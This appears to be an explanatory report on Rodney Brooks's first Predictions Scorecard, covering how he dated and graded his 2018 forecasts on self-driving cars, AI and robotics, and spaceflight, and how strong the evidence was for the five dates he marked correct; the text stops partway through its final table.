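# Rodney Brooks's first Predictions Scorecard (January 2019): the forecasts, the grading and the results

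## The forecasts of January 2018 and their three kinds of date

In the blog post *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks graded the dated forecasts he had published exactly a year earlier about self-driving cars, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and space travel. He marked five of the dates correct and none wrong. The post was the first of 32 gradings he promised, one every New Year's Day until 2050.

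Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he ran the AI laboratory. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics. The newspaper columnist Michael Hiltzik describes him as "nothing like a Luddite", and Brooks calls himself a techno-realist.

Brooks published the forecasts on 1 January 2018 under the title *My Dated Predictions*, a pun on the risk that some of them would age badly. He complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild claims about AI and would face no consequences if the claims failed. He put dates on his own forecasts, on a public page that he promised not to edit, so that readers could hold him to what he had written. He stopped at 2050 because he would then be 95 and suspected he would be too tired to keep arguing.

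Brooks also meant his dates to temper what he called "irrational exuberance". He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) that the press and the public had come to think that truck-driving jobs would soon disappear, roads would soon be safe and a refuge on Mars would soon take shape.

### How Brooks chose the dates

As a rule of thumb, Brooks judged how far off a technology was by how much of it already existed. If nobody has shown an idea working in a laboratory, it is a long, long way off, even if the physics is sound. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If versions of it are already in wide use and the remaining work is evolutionary, it may come fairly soon, as long as people want it.

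By this rule electric cars and reusable rockets are "easy", though Brooks meant this only relatively and also called the work brave and hard. A maker of electric cars can draw on more than a century of experience with brakes, wipers, seats and steering, and over 20 years with digital drivetrains. Reusable rockets also build on older technology. Germany mass-produced the liquid-fuelled V-2 in the 1940s, engineers were landing test vehicles softly on jet thrust in the 1950s, and the fins that steer SpaceX's returning Falcon boosters derive from Russian theory of the 1950s.

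Hyperloop, a proposal to shoot passenger capsules through a near-vacuum tube at hundreds of miles an hour, had no such predecessors. Its builders would need capsules with their own life support, stations that a passing capsule can cross safely, a way to rescue people stuck a hundred miles from the nearest stop, radio contact through a metal tube, land for the route, insurance, and customers willing to sit in a windowless pod. In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*, an article in the November 2018 issue of IEEE Spectrum, Brooks conceded that perhaps no single item is too hard, but the trouble is having to invent all of them. He also classed self-driving cars as hard, alongside fusion reactors and flying cars.

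Adoption then adds its own delay. In a September 2017 essay on seven mistakes people make about the future of AI, Brooks listed overestimating the speed of deployment as the seventh. A new copy of a program costs almost nothing, so web companies can change their products hourly, and people in software come to expect the same speed everywhere. Hardware costs money and stays in use for years. Brooks expected many of the cars on sale in 2017 to still be on the road in 2040, and he regularly saw factory machines running a version of Windows from 1990. A German team led by Ernst Dickmanns had driven an autonomous van for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987. Brooks thought real deployment might take four to six decades from that date, or until between 2027 and 2047.

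His favourite example of slow adoption is IPv6, the newer addressing scheme for the internet. IPv4, the older scheme, allows only about 4 billion addresses. Engineers had defined the replacement by 1996 and it faced no technical obstacle, yet IPv4 still carried 99% of traffic in 2014, and at the end of 2017 the share of IPv6 ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on where it was measured. Brooks admitted that his own heuristics would have made IPv6 universal by about 2010. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reported that IPv6 first passed half of all access to Google's services on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%, and that the average across several measures was 43%. The example therefore supports his general point about adoption, but it also shows that his method was too optimistic by well over a decade. IPv6 is a somewhat special case, because network operators found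 ways to stretch the old addresses and could put off the change.

The method can also miss in the other direction. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks (2026) said in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had not foreseen this growth. He had made no forecast about it, so it did not affect his grading.

The rule puts technologies in order but doesn't yield a year for any of them. Brooks did not show how "a long way off" becomes 2036 for one kind of flying-car milestone and 2042 for another, and the dates rest on his judgment after some four decades in the field. He agreed with a reader who thought the sequence of inventions more informative than the dates, and replied that sequencing had been part of his analysis. He attached rough durations to the stages only much later, in his August 2026 essay *Four Time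 Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He allowed ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, typically another twenty or more for software to spread, longer for hardware, and over fifty years of wide use before a technology reshapes the economy.

### What each kind of date means

Brooks used three labels, and sometimes put two of them together to make a window.

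| Kind of date | What it forecasts | Example from the 2018 list | What would refute the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET ("no earlier than") | The event will not happen before the start of the named year | Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales: NET 2027 | They reach 30% before 1 January 2027 |
| BY | The event will have happened by the end of the named year | A private company next launches people on a suborbital flight: BY 2018 | 2018 ends without such a launch |
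| NIML ("not in my lifetime") | The event will not happen before 2050 | Regular hyperloop service between two cities | Regular service starts before 2050 |
| Window (NET and BY together) | The event will happen between the two dates | Dexterous robot hands generally available: NET 2030, BY 2040 | The hands are generally available before 2030, or still are not when 2040 ends |

In 2018 Brooks did not say whether a named year meant its first day or its last, but the examples in the first scorecard show how he read the dates. Brooks (2019) treated a BY 2018 forecast as right if the event happened during 2018, and a NET 2019 forecast as right if the event had not happened by the end of 2018.

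He also reworded NIML slightly. In the 2018 list it means "not until after January 1st, 2050", and in the first scorecard it means not until beyond 31 December 2049. An event on 1 January 2050 would therefore refute a NIML forecast only under the 2018 wording. This one-day difference is unlikely to affect the grading of any forecast.

NET is easier to misread. A reader involved with Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether each date was the point by which Brooks thought the event 50% likely to have happened. Brooks replied that a NET date meant he was "100% sure" the event would not come earlier, and that he was not claiming it would come in that year, or ever. A NET forecast is therefore still correct if the event never happens. For example, Brooks gave NET 2036 for a flying car that any US resident with enough money can buy, but noted a real possibility that this would not happen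 by 2050.

Brooks expected arguments over definitions and had just had one on Twitter, where he had remarked that astronauts first reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the spacecraft's tracking had used Kalman filtering, a statistical method for estimating a position from noisy measurements, and that this counted as machine learning. Brooks thought the inference absurd and resolved to be specific. He therefore required that a flying car be able to drive anywhere a car can, and carry someone in office clothes, with a few hours' training and no pilot's licence, on a 100-mile trip largely through the air. Other entries were less specific, and when a reader asked what would count as a dexterous hand, Brooks answered that he would know one when he shook hands with it.

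### The three tables

Of the 18 rows on cars, 12 concern driverless vehicles. The others cover flying cars, electric cars and a scheme for carrying private cars underground on pallets. Brooks gives NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with marked pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day. (When he reprinted the tables in July 2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gave 2021, apparently a copying error.) He gives NET 2025 for service in ten major cities, NET 2028 for service in 50 of the 100 biggest, and NET 2032 for a taxi that picks up and drops off passengers anywhere they like, even if only within a limited area.

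These dates reflect Brooks's expectation that cities would give driverless cars their own lanes and zones, rather than that they would replace ordinary cars one for one. He forecast that between 2027 and 2031 some major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area. He added that his milestones concerned sustainable businesses, not demonstrations, but only the row about a self-parking garage mentions profit. That left room for argument about what a taxi company would have to achieve.

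Six of the 14 rows on AI and robotics are about opinion: when academics, journalists and investors would recognise the limits of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the dominant method at the time), when people would generally agree on a successor, and when they would stop treating the Turing test and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as measures of progress. When one reader objected that the general idea behind deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed that the techniques would stay useful, but said he expected the bubble of hype around them to burst.

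The other eight rows are about what machines can do, and most involve a physical body. Brooks split three of these forecasts into stages. He predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, would not appear as a laboratory demonstration before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. He gave the date NET 2028 for a robot that can help an elderly person with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He gave the same date for the deployment of robots that carry a parcel from a vehicle to just inside the front door.

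A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog has a later date, NET 2048. One reader thought dog-like robots should come before dexterous ones, and expected them within five years, because dog-level intelligence evolved long before skilled hands and because a robot that only has to *seem* faithful can take shortcuts. Brooks answered that two NET dates do not determine which will happen first, and that he expected more money to go into dexterity than into "dogness". The last row, a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, in the way a six-year-old understands humans, is NIML.

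In several of the space table's 11 rows, Brooks was answering SpaceX's published schedules. The company had spoken of landing cargo on Mars by 2022, but he gave NET 2026 and thought even that optimistic. It had also planned to send two paying customers around the Moon on its Falcon Heavy rocket in late 2018, for which he gave NET 2020. He had in mind the history of the Falcon Heavy, which SpaceX had announced in 2011 for a first flight in 2013 and had still not flown when he published. He gave NET 2032 for people on Mars using supplies landed earlier, NET 2036 for a permanent colony there, and NIML for rocket travel between cities on Earth. Brooks admitted that the forecasts as a whole lean towards the United States, where most of the people he was arguing with lived.

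### How many dates, and of what kind

Brooks published no total. By this report's count, there are 43 rows and 53 dates in all, because some rows have a window or several stages.

| Table | Rows | NET | BY | NIML | No label | Dates in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 18 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| AI and robotics | 14 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Space | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 43 | 36 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 53 |

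Brooks left one date unlabelled, in his forecast for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into recognisable patterns. He gave NET 2023 for a laboratory demonstration but only "2025" for deployed systems. He may have meant NET again, but his comment that deployment would follow quickly, because home speakers were already on sale, would suit a BY date equally well.

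The NET and NIML dates make up 42 of the 53. In roughly four cases out of five, Brooks was forecasting that something would not happen before a stated year or not in his lifetime. That fits his belief that nearly everything takes longer than people expect. Only ten dates commit him to something happening, and six of those mark the end of a window. The other four fall between 2017 and 2020, and three of them concern what academics and journalists would write about deep learning. Even so, when a reader asked whether China's investment in AI might disrupt his timetable, Brooks replied that his only worry was having used too many BYs.

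## How the scorecard decides whether a forecast was right

Brooks left the 2018 post unchanged, including its typos, and graded the forecasts on a copy. For the first scorecard, he copied in the three tables, renamed the comments column "2018 Comments" and added a fourth column for updates. He corrected one typo in the copy, in the row about taxis in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village. Each entry in the new column starts with the date he wrote it, so the six from the first grading are tagged 20190101. He then coloured the dates whose outcomes he thought he could already determine, including one that was not yet due, for a tourist flight around the Moon.

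In later years Brooks copied the tables from the previous scorecard instead of the 2018 post, which is probably how the wrong year for the first driverless taxi service reached the July 2026 tables. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) still gave NET 2022, but *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) gave the wrong year, NET 2021. In January 2026 Brooks nevertheless wrote that he had never changed the text of the first three columns. The error did not affect the grade, because he had called the forecast correct in January 2022, when a NET 2022 date comes due. Readers can find such errors by checking later tables against the unchanged 2018 post.

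### The colours

| Colour | Meaning | When a date gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Green ("LawnGreen") | Accurate | The event did not happen before the NET date, or it happened by the BY date |
| Red ("Tomato") | Too pessimistic | The event happened before the NET date, or a NIML event happened before 2050 |
| Blue ("DeepSkyBlue") | Too optimistic | The BY date passed without the event |
| Pale blue ("LightSkyBlue") | Too optimistic in hindsight | The NET date went green, but years later the event still has not happened |

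Brooks colours each date separately, so a row with a window gets two verdicts. Apart from the pale blue, a NET or NIML date can be wrong only by being too pessimistic, and a BY date only by being too optimistic. A BY date is still green if the event comes ten years early. In 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble the event he forecast but in his view fall short of it.

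In the first scorecard, Brooks said only that he "may start" using pale blue, without saying how many years would have to pass. He first used it in January 2022, for a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars (NET 2021). A year earlier, he had called himself "technically correct" about the lane, while noting that nobody seemed to be working on one. With no fixed waiting period, Brooks decides whether an unfulfilled NET date stays green or turns pale blue.

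The reason for a delay does not affect a forecast's colour. Brooks would not let other forecasters blame Covid for their failed predictions about 2020. He argued that excusing Covid would also mean excusing a technical problem that turned out harder than expected, or a product that customers didn't like, and his case was that people underestimate how much such surprises matter. He applied the same rule to himself in July 2026. He had forecast that suborbital tourist flights would be leaving more than once a week by 2026, and when the rocket company Blue Origin paused its flights to concentrate on the Moon, he conceded that he had been too optimistic.

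### A window worked through

For the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, Brooks gave the window NET 2023 BY 2027. The two dates get these colours, depending on when the event happens:

| The event happens in | NET 2023 | BY 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Red | Green |
| 2025 | Green from 1 January 2023 | Green once it happens |
| 2029 | Green from 1 January 2023, perhaps pale blue later | Blue from 1 January 2028 |
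| Never | Green from 1 January 2023, perhaps pale blue later | Blue from 1 January 2028 |

Only an event between 2023 and 2027 earns two greens, but every other outcome still earns one, at least until Brooks decides to use the pale blue. A window that misses completely therefore adds one to the count of correct dates as well as one to the count of wrong ones. (The green in the 2022 row follows from the wording of the rule. None of his windows has yet failed in that way.)

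The NET column also shows that a NET date only has to reach the start of the named year without the event happening to turn green, so only an early event can make it wrong. NIML dates work the same way, but with 2050 as the year.

A NET date can therefore be green even when Brooks himself thinks it was badly placed. In July 2026 he called his forecasts for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expected to tick them off in 2032 and 2036 as "having been not wrong". "Not wrong" describes a green NET date better than his phrase in the first scorecard, where he said green meant he "got things exactly right".

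### What the colours cannot measure

The colours do not show how far off a forecast was. If Brooks says BY 2018, the date is the same blue whether the event comes in January 2019 or in 2040. The colours also do not show how confident he was, because he gave no probabilities.

Forecasters who do give probabilities can use a finer measure called the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

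Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Brooks gave NET 2022 for the driverless taxi service. One reader might take this to mean a 10% chance that the service starts before 2022, and another a 40% chance. These are illustrative figures, not Brooks's. The table below uses 0%, the literal reading of his remark that he was "100% sure" nothing would happen before a NET date.

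| Chance of the event before 2022 | Score if it does not happen by then | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brooks's colour in each case | Green | Red |

If no service starts before 2022, the 40% forecast scores sixteen times as badly as the 10% forecast, but both are green. If a service starts, the 40% forecast scores much better, but both are red.

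The difference matters more over a long list. Suppose that ten NET dates come due and one of the events has happened early. A forecaster who gave each event a 0% chance of happening early has an average Brier score of 0.10, where lower is better. One who gave each a 10% chance scores 0.09, and one who gave each a 40% chance scores 0.18. The 10% forecaster does best because one in ten of the events happened early. Brooks's system gives all three forecasters nine greens and one red, so it doesn't show whose probabilities were most accurate.

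Brooks probably did not mean 0% literally. Brooks (2020) wrote that he worried one of his dates might prove too pessimistic, though he declined to say which. If he had given each date a probability, he could have recorded that doubt by revising one of the probabilities.

Future Perfect's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) gives a probability for each forecast but, to keep the scoring simple, counts any forecast above 50% as correct if the event happened. A forecast of 55% therefore earned as much credit as one of 95%. Readers can still calculate Brier scores from the published probabilities, but they cannot do this for Brooks's forecasts.

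### Objections to the grading

Brooks grades his own forecasts. In January 2025, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, debated this in the thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*. The user qznc thought anyone who wants a credible scorecard should use a third-party platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket. Another user, coderintherye, accused Brooks of moving the goalposts and preferred prediction markets, where a question closes only on outcomes the market has specified.

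In 2018, a reader asked Brooks whether his dates stood for 50% probabilities. The reader wanted to put some of the forecasts on Metaculus so that other people could express in numbers how much they agreed. Brooks replied that his use of NET dates would already make it "relatively easy to score me".

The best defence of Brooks's grading is that the forecasts are public and fixed, so he cannot quietly drop one that goes badly. He has also marked himself down when he could have avoided it. He forecast that venture capitalists would not realise before 2021 that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off. In 2018 he had noted that there would be no way to know exactly when they changed their minds, so he could easily have left that date green. But he admitted that many investors had seen through the hype sooner, that he had been too pessimistic, and that he had written the forecast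 out of frustration. He also forecast that 50 big cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In July 2026 he made that forecast easier to prove wrong by agreeing to count taxi services with remote human helpers as driverless.

These are signs of good faith, although relaxing the condition did not hurt his score, since he still judged the forecast correct. Fixed wording also doesn't settle who decides what the words mean, and outside coverage hasn't settled it either. Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, told newspaper readers that the forecasts had "held up very well", but he relied on Brooks's own marks. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, would help more. It describes a website that collects experts' forecasts from blogs, podcasts and interviews as well as from forecasting platforms. If a forecast is too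 vague for a Brier score, graders would either make it more precise or give a rough verdict and say how unsure they are. That would suit Brooks's list better than a betting market, which needs exact terms from the start.

Loose wording is a more serious problem than self-grading alone, because it lets the grader choose how to read the forecast. The Hacker News user sashank_1509 thought Brooks's standard for driverless taxis was so ambiguous that nothing done by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, would ever meet it. Even if the cars needed human help only once in a thousand miles, the user argued, Brooks could calculate that this would mean 3.26 billion interventions over the 3.26 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, and conclude that the cars do not drive themselves. The user mvdtnz answered that if humans are operating the cars, they are not self-driving by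 any sensible definition. Brooks's 2018 wording doesn't settle the matter, because he wrote "driverless" without saying whether remote help is allowed.

Brooks conceded in 2018 that it was "almost impossible" to be precise about what he was predicting. This matters more for some forecasts than others. Companies later used the name "flying car" for electric multi-rotor aircraft that can't drive on roads, but his 2018 definition already excluded them. He had no comparable definition for the "next big thing" in AI. Brooks holds that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became the next big thing in 2023. sashank_1509 maintains that they are just deep learning on a larger scale, and so cannot be what comes after it. Both readings fit the words "beyond deep learning".

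Many of the forecasts may also have been too easy. In the *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* thread, the user rexreed pointed out that anyone can say flying cars will be in widespread use no earlier than 2025, and that the statement would still be true if they arrived in 2060. A bold forecast would name a year and allow an error of one or two years either way. The user Denzel replied that Brooks's "no earlier than" (NET) dates were answers to overconfident executives, and that they look obvious only if you forget what those executives were promising.

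Some of Brooks's NET ("no earlier than") dates contradicted companies that had staked money or their reputations on earlier ones. Brooks has kept a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Ford, for example, had expected to bring the technology to market in 2021. According to Brooks, Ford and Volkswagen instead shut down Argo, their joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion. Brooks included flying cars in his own forecasts because Uber had talked of autonomous flying taxis by about 2020 or 2021.

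A NET forecast can also come close to failing. Brooks had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and some people on social media called this far too pessimistic. In the third quarter of 2022 the share was 6%, and sales had grown by 68% in a year. Brooks calculated that even 50% annual growth would bring the share to 30% in 2026, which would have made his forecast wrong. Growth then slowed sharply, and the forecast held.

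Denzel's defence is weaker for forecasts where nobody had promised an earlier date. Brooks gave NET 2045 (no earlier than 2045) for most US cities banning parking and human drivers from most of their downtowns, and he named no company or city that expected this sooner. By July 2026 Brooks thought that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had considered such a ban over a sizeable area.

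## The five dates marked correct and the taxi forecast left open

In January 2019, Brooks marked five of the 53 dates on his 2018 list as correct and none as wrong. Two of the five concern doubts about deep learning and three concern spaceflight. His evidence is much better for the spaceflight dates than for the deep learning ones.

### Academic doubts about deep learning (BY 2017)

Brooks forecast "academic rumblings about the limits of Deep Learning" by the end of 2017, but he published the list on 1 January 2018, when that deadline had just passed. He wrote beside the date that this was already happening and that "the pace will pick up". The date could therefore be wrong only if he had misjudged the recent past. His remark about the pace was a prediction, but it is in the comments column, which he does not grade.

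Brooks's forecast was correct, but it described something that had already happened. In the first scorecard, he wrote that 2017 had brought a "new cottage industry" of adversarial attacks, in which researchers construct images that make a network give a confident and ridiculous answer, but this work had begun earlier. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites papers on fooling neural networks from 2014 and 2015, and one from 2017 in which changing a single pixel was enough. Some academics were also complaining in public. *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2017) reported that Michael Jordan, a machine learning expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had told a panel that June that there was "way too much hype" about chatbots. A strict grader would mark the forecast correct, but would have done the same if Brooks had dated it BY 2015.

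The two papers Brooks described in most detail are from 2018, so they support his remark about the pace but not the date itself. Defenders of deep learning had argued that constructed images would never turn up in practice. Brooks's answer, that researchers had now fooled networks with "completely natural" images, is only partly accurate.

Alcorn and colleagues, most of them at Auburn University, bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 most realistic, 20 of vehicles and 10 of street objects such as a traffic light. They rendered each one against a plain background and gave the pictures to Inception-v3, a Google network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. When they showed the objects from ordinary angles, the network labelled 83% of the pictures correctly. When they turned and moved the objects at random, it labelled only 3.09% correctly for the median object.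 Tilting an object about 8 degrees from a pose the network had labelled correctly was typically enough to produce a wrong label.

Other networks failed on the odd poses too. AlexNet and ResNet-50, which had learned from the same photographs as Inception-v3, failed on more than 99% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. YOLOv3, which had learned from a different collection, failed on 75.5%. After the team trained AlexNet on odd poses as well, its error rate on the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects held back from the training it was still 89.2%. AlexNet had apparently learned how those 30 objects look from odd angles, but little about how buses or trucks in general look when they tip over.

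The 3% figure doesn't measure how often a self-driving car would go wrong. Random sampling gives an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one, and it includes objects that look small because they are far from the camera, on which the network did worse. Nearly all the images were also computer renderings. But the team found real photographs that caused the same mistakes, and Brooks showed his readers one of a school bus lying on its side across a snowy road.

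Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it into another. In their main example, they pasted an elephant at different positions in a photograph of a living room and ran each version through an object detector, a network that draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture. The detector missed the elephant in several positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book in some versions, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

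One likely cause is that a detector uses an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blanked out everything in the box except the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

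They also measured how often a pasted object disrupted the detection of other objects, using 29 images and a dense grid of positions. By a fairly loose standard, this happened in 20.6% of positions, but in only 4.5% of those where the pasted object covered no other object. Much of the disruption therefore came from one object partly hiding another, a long-known difficulty. Brooks told his readers that the network often could neither understand the scene nor identify the pasted object. The paper has striking examples of both failures, but its statistics cover only the disruption to the other objects.

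Brooks told a commenter that deep learning has "a serious problem" with spatial composition in images, meaning how parts and objects fit together in space. Both papers support him on the networks of 2018. Later models have a mixed record on odd poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), people and models chose between two names for each rotated object. People scored 98.9% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, but most of the other models did much worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%. Unexpected settings also remained hard in 2025. In *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5's score fell from 100 to about 61 when the questions were about objects that did not suit the scene. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) shows that recent models usually detect that an object has turned but often misjudge the angle.

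### Press reports on deep learning and games (BY 2018)

Brooks forecast that by the end of 2018 the technical press would start reporting on the limits of deep learning and the "limits of reinforcement learning of game play". Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it when it does well. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had used it to build programs that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

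As evidence, Brooks linked to a PC Magazine article on the limits of language understanding and a Forbes article on the overhyping of deep learning. He also cited a national security newsletter that warned of another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. It quoted the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who announced in 1958 that computers could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning. Brooks's other evidence was a Harvard Magazine report on the dangers of letting inadequate AI systems make decisions about people, and many stories about an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that learned a bias against women from past hiring decisions.

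These links cover deep learning well enough, though the Harvard and Amazon stories are more about unfair decisions than about a limit of the method. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018) also supports Brooks. In it, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton warned that opportunists were making overblown claims. But this part of the forecast, like the one about academics, had already come true when Brooks made it. *Understanding The Limits Of Deep Learning* (Yao, 2017) had covered the subject in the technical press in March 2017, and the technology site VentureBeat carried the same article.

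Brooks gave no visible support for the part about games, since he didn't mention games or reinforcement learning when describing any of the stories he linked. A year later he cited doubts about the practical value of game-playing results, but he listed them among the blog posts and position papers of 2019, so they came too late and weren't quite from the technical press. Researchers certainly had such doubts. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, had criticised deep reinforcement learning. A technical magazine may well have covered the subject in 2018, but Brooks didn't cite one. Since he joined the two subjects with "and", a strict grader wouldn't mark the prediction correct until someone produced such an article.

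Within weeks, a reader commented that they were surprised the list included no landmark video games. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had just beaten a professional StarCraft II player. Brooks replied that he had not talked about video games at all, either forgetting or not counting his own row about game play. He added that his doctoral student David Chapman had written a program in 1990 that could beat a video game called Pengi, and that students in his MIT class in the 1990s had often built game-playing programs as term projects, with at least a billion times less computation than DeepMind used. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion more than 20 years earlier. He thought the excitement about games meant "diddly-squat for the advancement of AI".

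The reader objected that StarCraft offers vastly more moves and options than Go, and that the AI community was wildly excited about the result. Brooks answered that only "hype-notists" and fans were excited, that there was no breakthrough, and that his essays explained why. He did not address the point about complexity. In January 2020 he argued more fully that games supply massive amounts of relevant data, whereas most real problems supply very little. He also challenged anyone to make a Go program play on a board of a different size without retraining it, since a human player would adapt at once. This is a reasonable case for the limits he had in mind, but his own argument is not the press coverage he had forecast.

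Brooks conceded that more than 99% of stories in the popular press still tended to treat deep learning as the greatest technical breakthrough in human history, especially in their headlines. He gave no count, so the figure is presumably rhetorical. Such coverage doesn't contradict this forecast, which concerns the technical press, but it was a bad sign for his other forecast that the popular press would be declaring the era of deep learning over by 2020.

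### A private crewed flight (BY 2018)

Brooks marked this forecast correct because Virgin Galactic had fulfilled it on 13 December 2018. Two pilots flew the company's rocket plane to 82.7 km (51.4 miles) above California and glided back to land.

Whether they reached space depends on where space begins. The US Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration award astronaut wings to people who fly above 50 miles (about 80 km). The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which keeps the world's aviation records, uses 100 km, known as the Kármán line. Virgin Galactic passed the lower boundary and fell more than 17 km short of the higher one.

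A strict grader should agree with Brooks that this flight met his forecast, which was for the "next launch of people" by a private company on a "sub-orbital flight" and gave no altitude. The flight left most of the atmosphere and came down without circling the Earth, which makes it sub-orbital in the ordinary sense, and the US authorities counted it as a spaceflight. Someone could still object that "next" implied the same height as the earlier private flights, though this reads a lot into one word. Those flights, by SpaceShipOne in 2004, all had to pass 100 km to count as spaceflights for the prize its builders were pursuing, and no private company took people that high on a sub-orbital flight again until 2021.

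This forecast could also easily have failed. Virgin Galactic had been promising passenger flights for over a decade, and in 2014 an earlier plane of the same type had broken up on a test flight, killing one of its pilots. Brooks's rule of thumb does support the forecast, because the design had already worked in SpaceShipOne.

### People in orbit on a US rocket (NET 2019)

No one had gone into orbit on an American rocket since the last Space Shuttle flight in July 2011. NASA was paying SpaceX and Boeing to build capsules that would end its dependence on Russia. When Brooks wrote the list, he noted that the "current schedule says 2018" and forecast that a crewed flight would not happen before 2019.

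No US rocket carried people into orbit in 2018, and by the end of the year Boeing and SpaceX were both promising 2019. The event is clear-cut, so a strict grader would agree with the mark. The forecast was not especially daring, because NASA had originally wanted the flights to begin in 2017 and anyone who had followed the programme had reason to expect another delay. The same row has two BY dates, 2021 for the first company and 2022 for a second, which remained open.

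### Two tourists around the Moon (NET 2020)

SpaceX's most recent target for flying two paying customers around the Moon on a Falcon Heavy was the last quarter of 2018. Brooks wrote that this was "not going to happen" and predicted the flight would happen no earlier than 2020.

That date was not due until 1 January 2020, but Brooks graded it early. During 2018 SpaceX had postponed the trip to 2023 and moved it to a much larger rocket still in development, then called the BFR and now called Starship. Brooks observed that the trip had slipped by five years in one year.

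A very strict grader would have waited, since SpaceX could have changed its plans again. But the risk was tiny, because SpaceX would have had to return to a rocket it had dropped for this purpose, make it safe for passengers and fly them around the Moon, all within twelve months. Brooks's specific wording also helped him, since a trip on any other rocket would not have been the event he described. If he had waited to grade this forecast, his score would have been four out of four.

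### The driverless taxi (NET 2022)

None of the dates for cars had come due, but Brooks commented on the forecast for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city. He wrote that companies had announced a few such services, all of which still carried safety drivers. Some ran on fixed routes, which made them shuttle buses rather than taxis. Those that worked like taxis accepted only a very small number of pre-approved customers.

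Waymo's service was the best known. On 5 December 2018 the company opened Waymo One, a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The first customers were a few hundred people from an earlier trial, and a safety driver rode in the car. A year earlier, Brooks had noted that Waymo had just begun testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads around Phoenix. The company was evidently not ready to rely on such cars for ordinary paid rides, so Waymo One did not contradict his predicted date.

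Brooks then specified that a truly driverless service has no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". The 2018 list has no such condition.

Each added condition makes an early event less likely, so a NET date is more likely to be graded correct. Suppose a company had opened a taxi service in 2021 with empty driver's seats and a remote operator who could steer the cars. A reader of the 2018 list could have called it driverless and coloured the date red, while a reader of the first scorecard would have coloured it green. It is also unclear what counts as "operating". Steering a car from an office clearly does, but a remote operator might only watch the car, or suggest a route around an obstacle and leave the driving to the software. Brooks took the broad view in January 2020, when he counted the remote monitoring of every ride against Waymo's newer service in Chandler,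 a suburb of Phoenix.

A car that someone drives from an office still has a driver, so Brooks's condition is a fair reading of "driverless". He also stated it publicly three years before the forecast date, when no service was close to proving him wrong. Even so, the safest way to grade this forecast is to give a verdict under each wording and say whether the verdicts differ.

### How much five out of five is worth

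Imagine a forecaster who knew nothing about AI or rockets and said that none of these five things would happen before 2020.

| Date marked correct | Could it still have failed after Brooks published it? | Would "nothing before 2020" have been right? |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doubts about deep learning, BY 2017 | No | No |
| Press reports on deep learning and games, BY 2018 | Only the part about games | No |
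| Private crewed flight, BY 2018 | Yes | No |
| People in orbit on a US rocket, NET 2019 | Yes | Yes |
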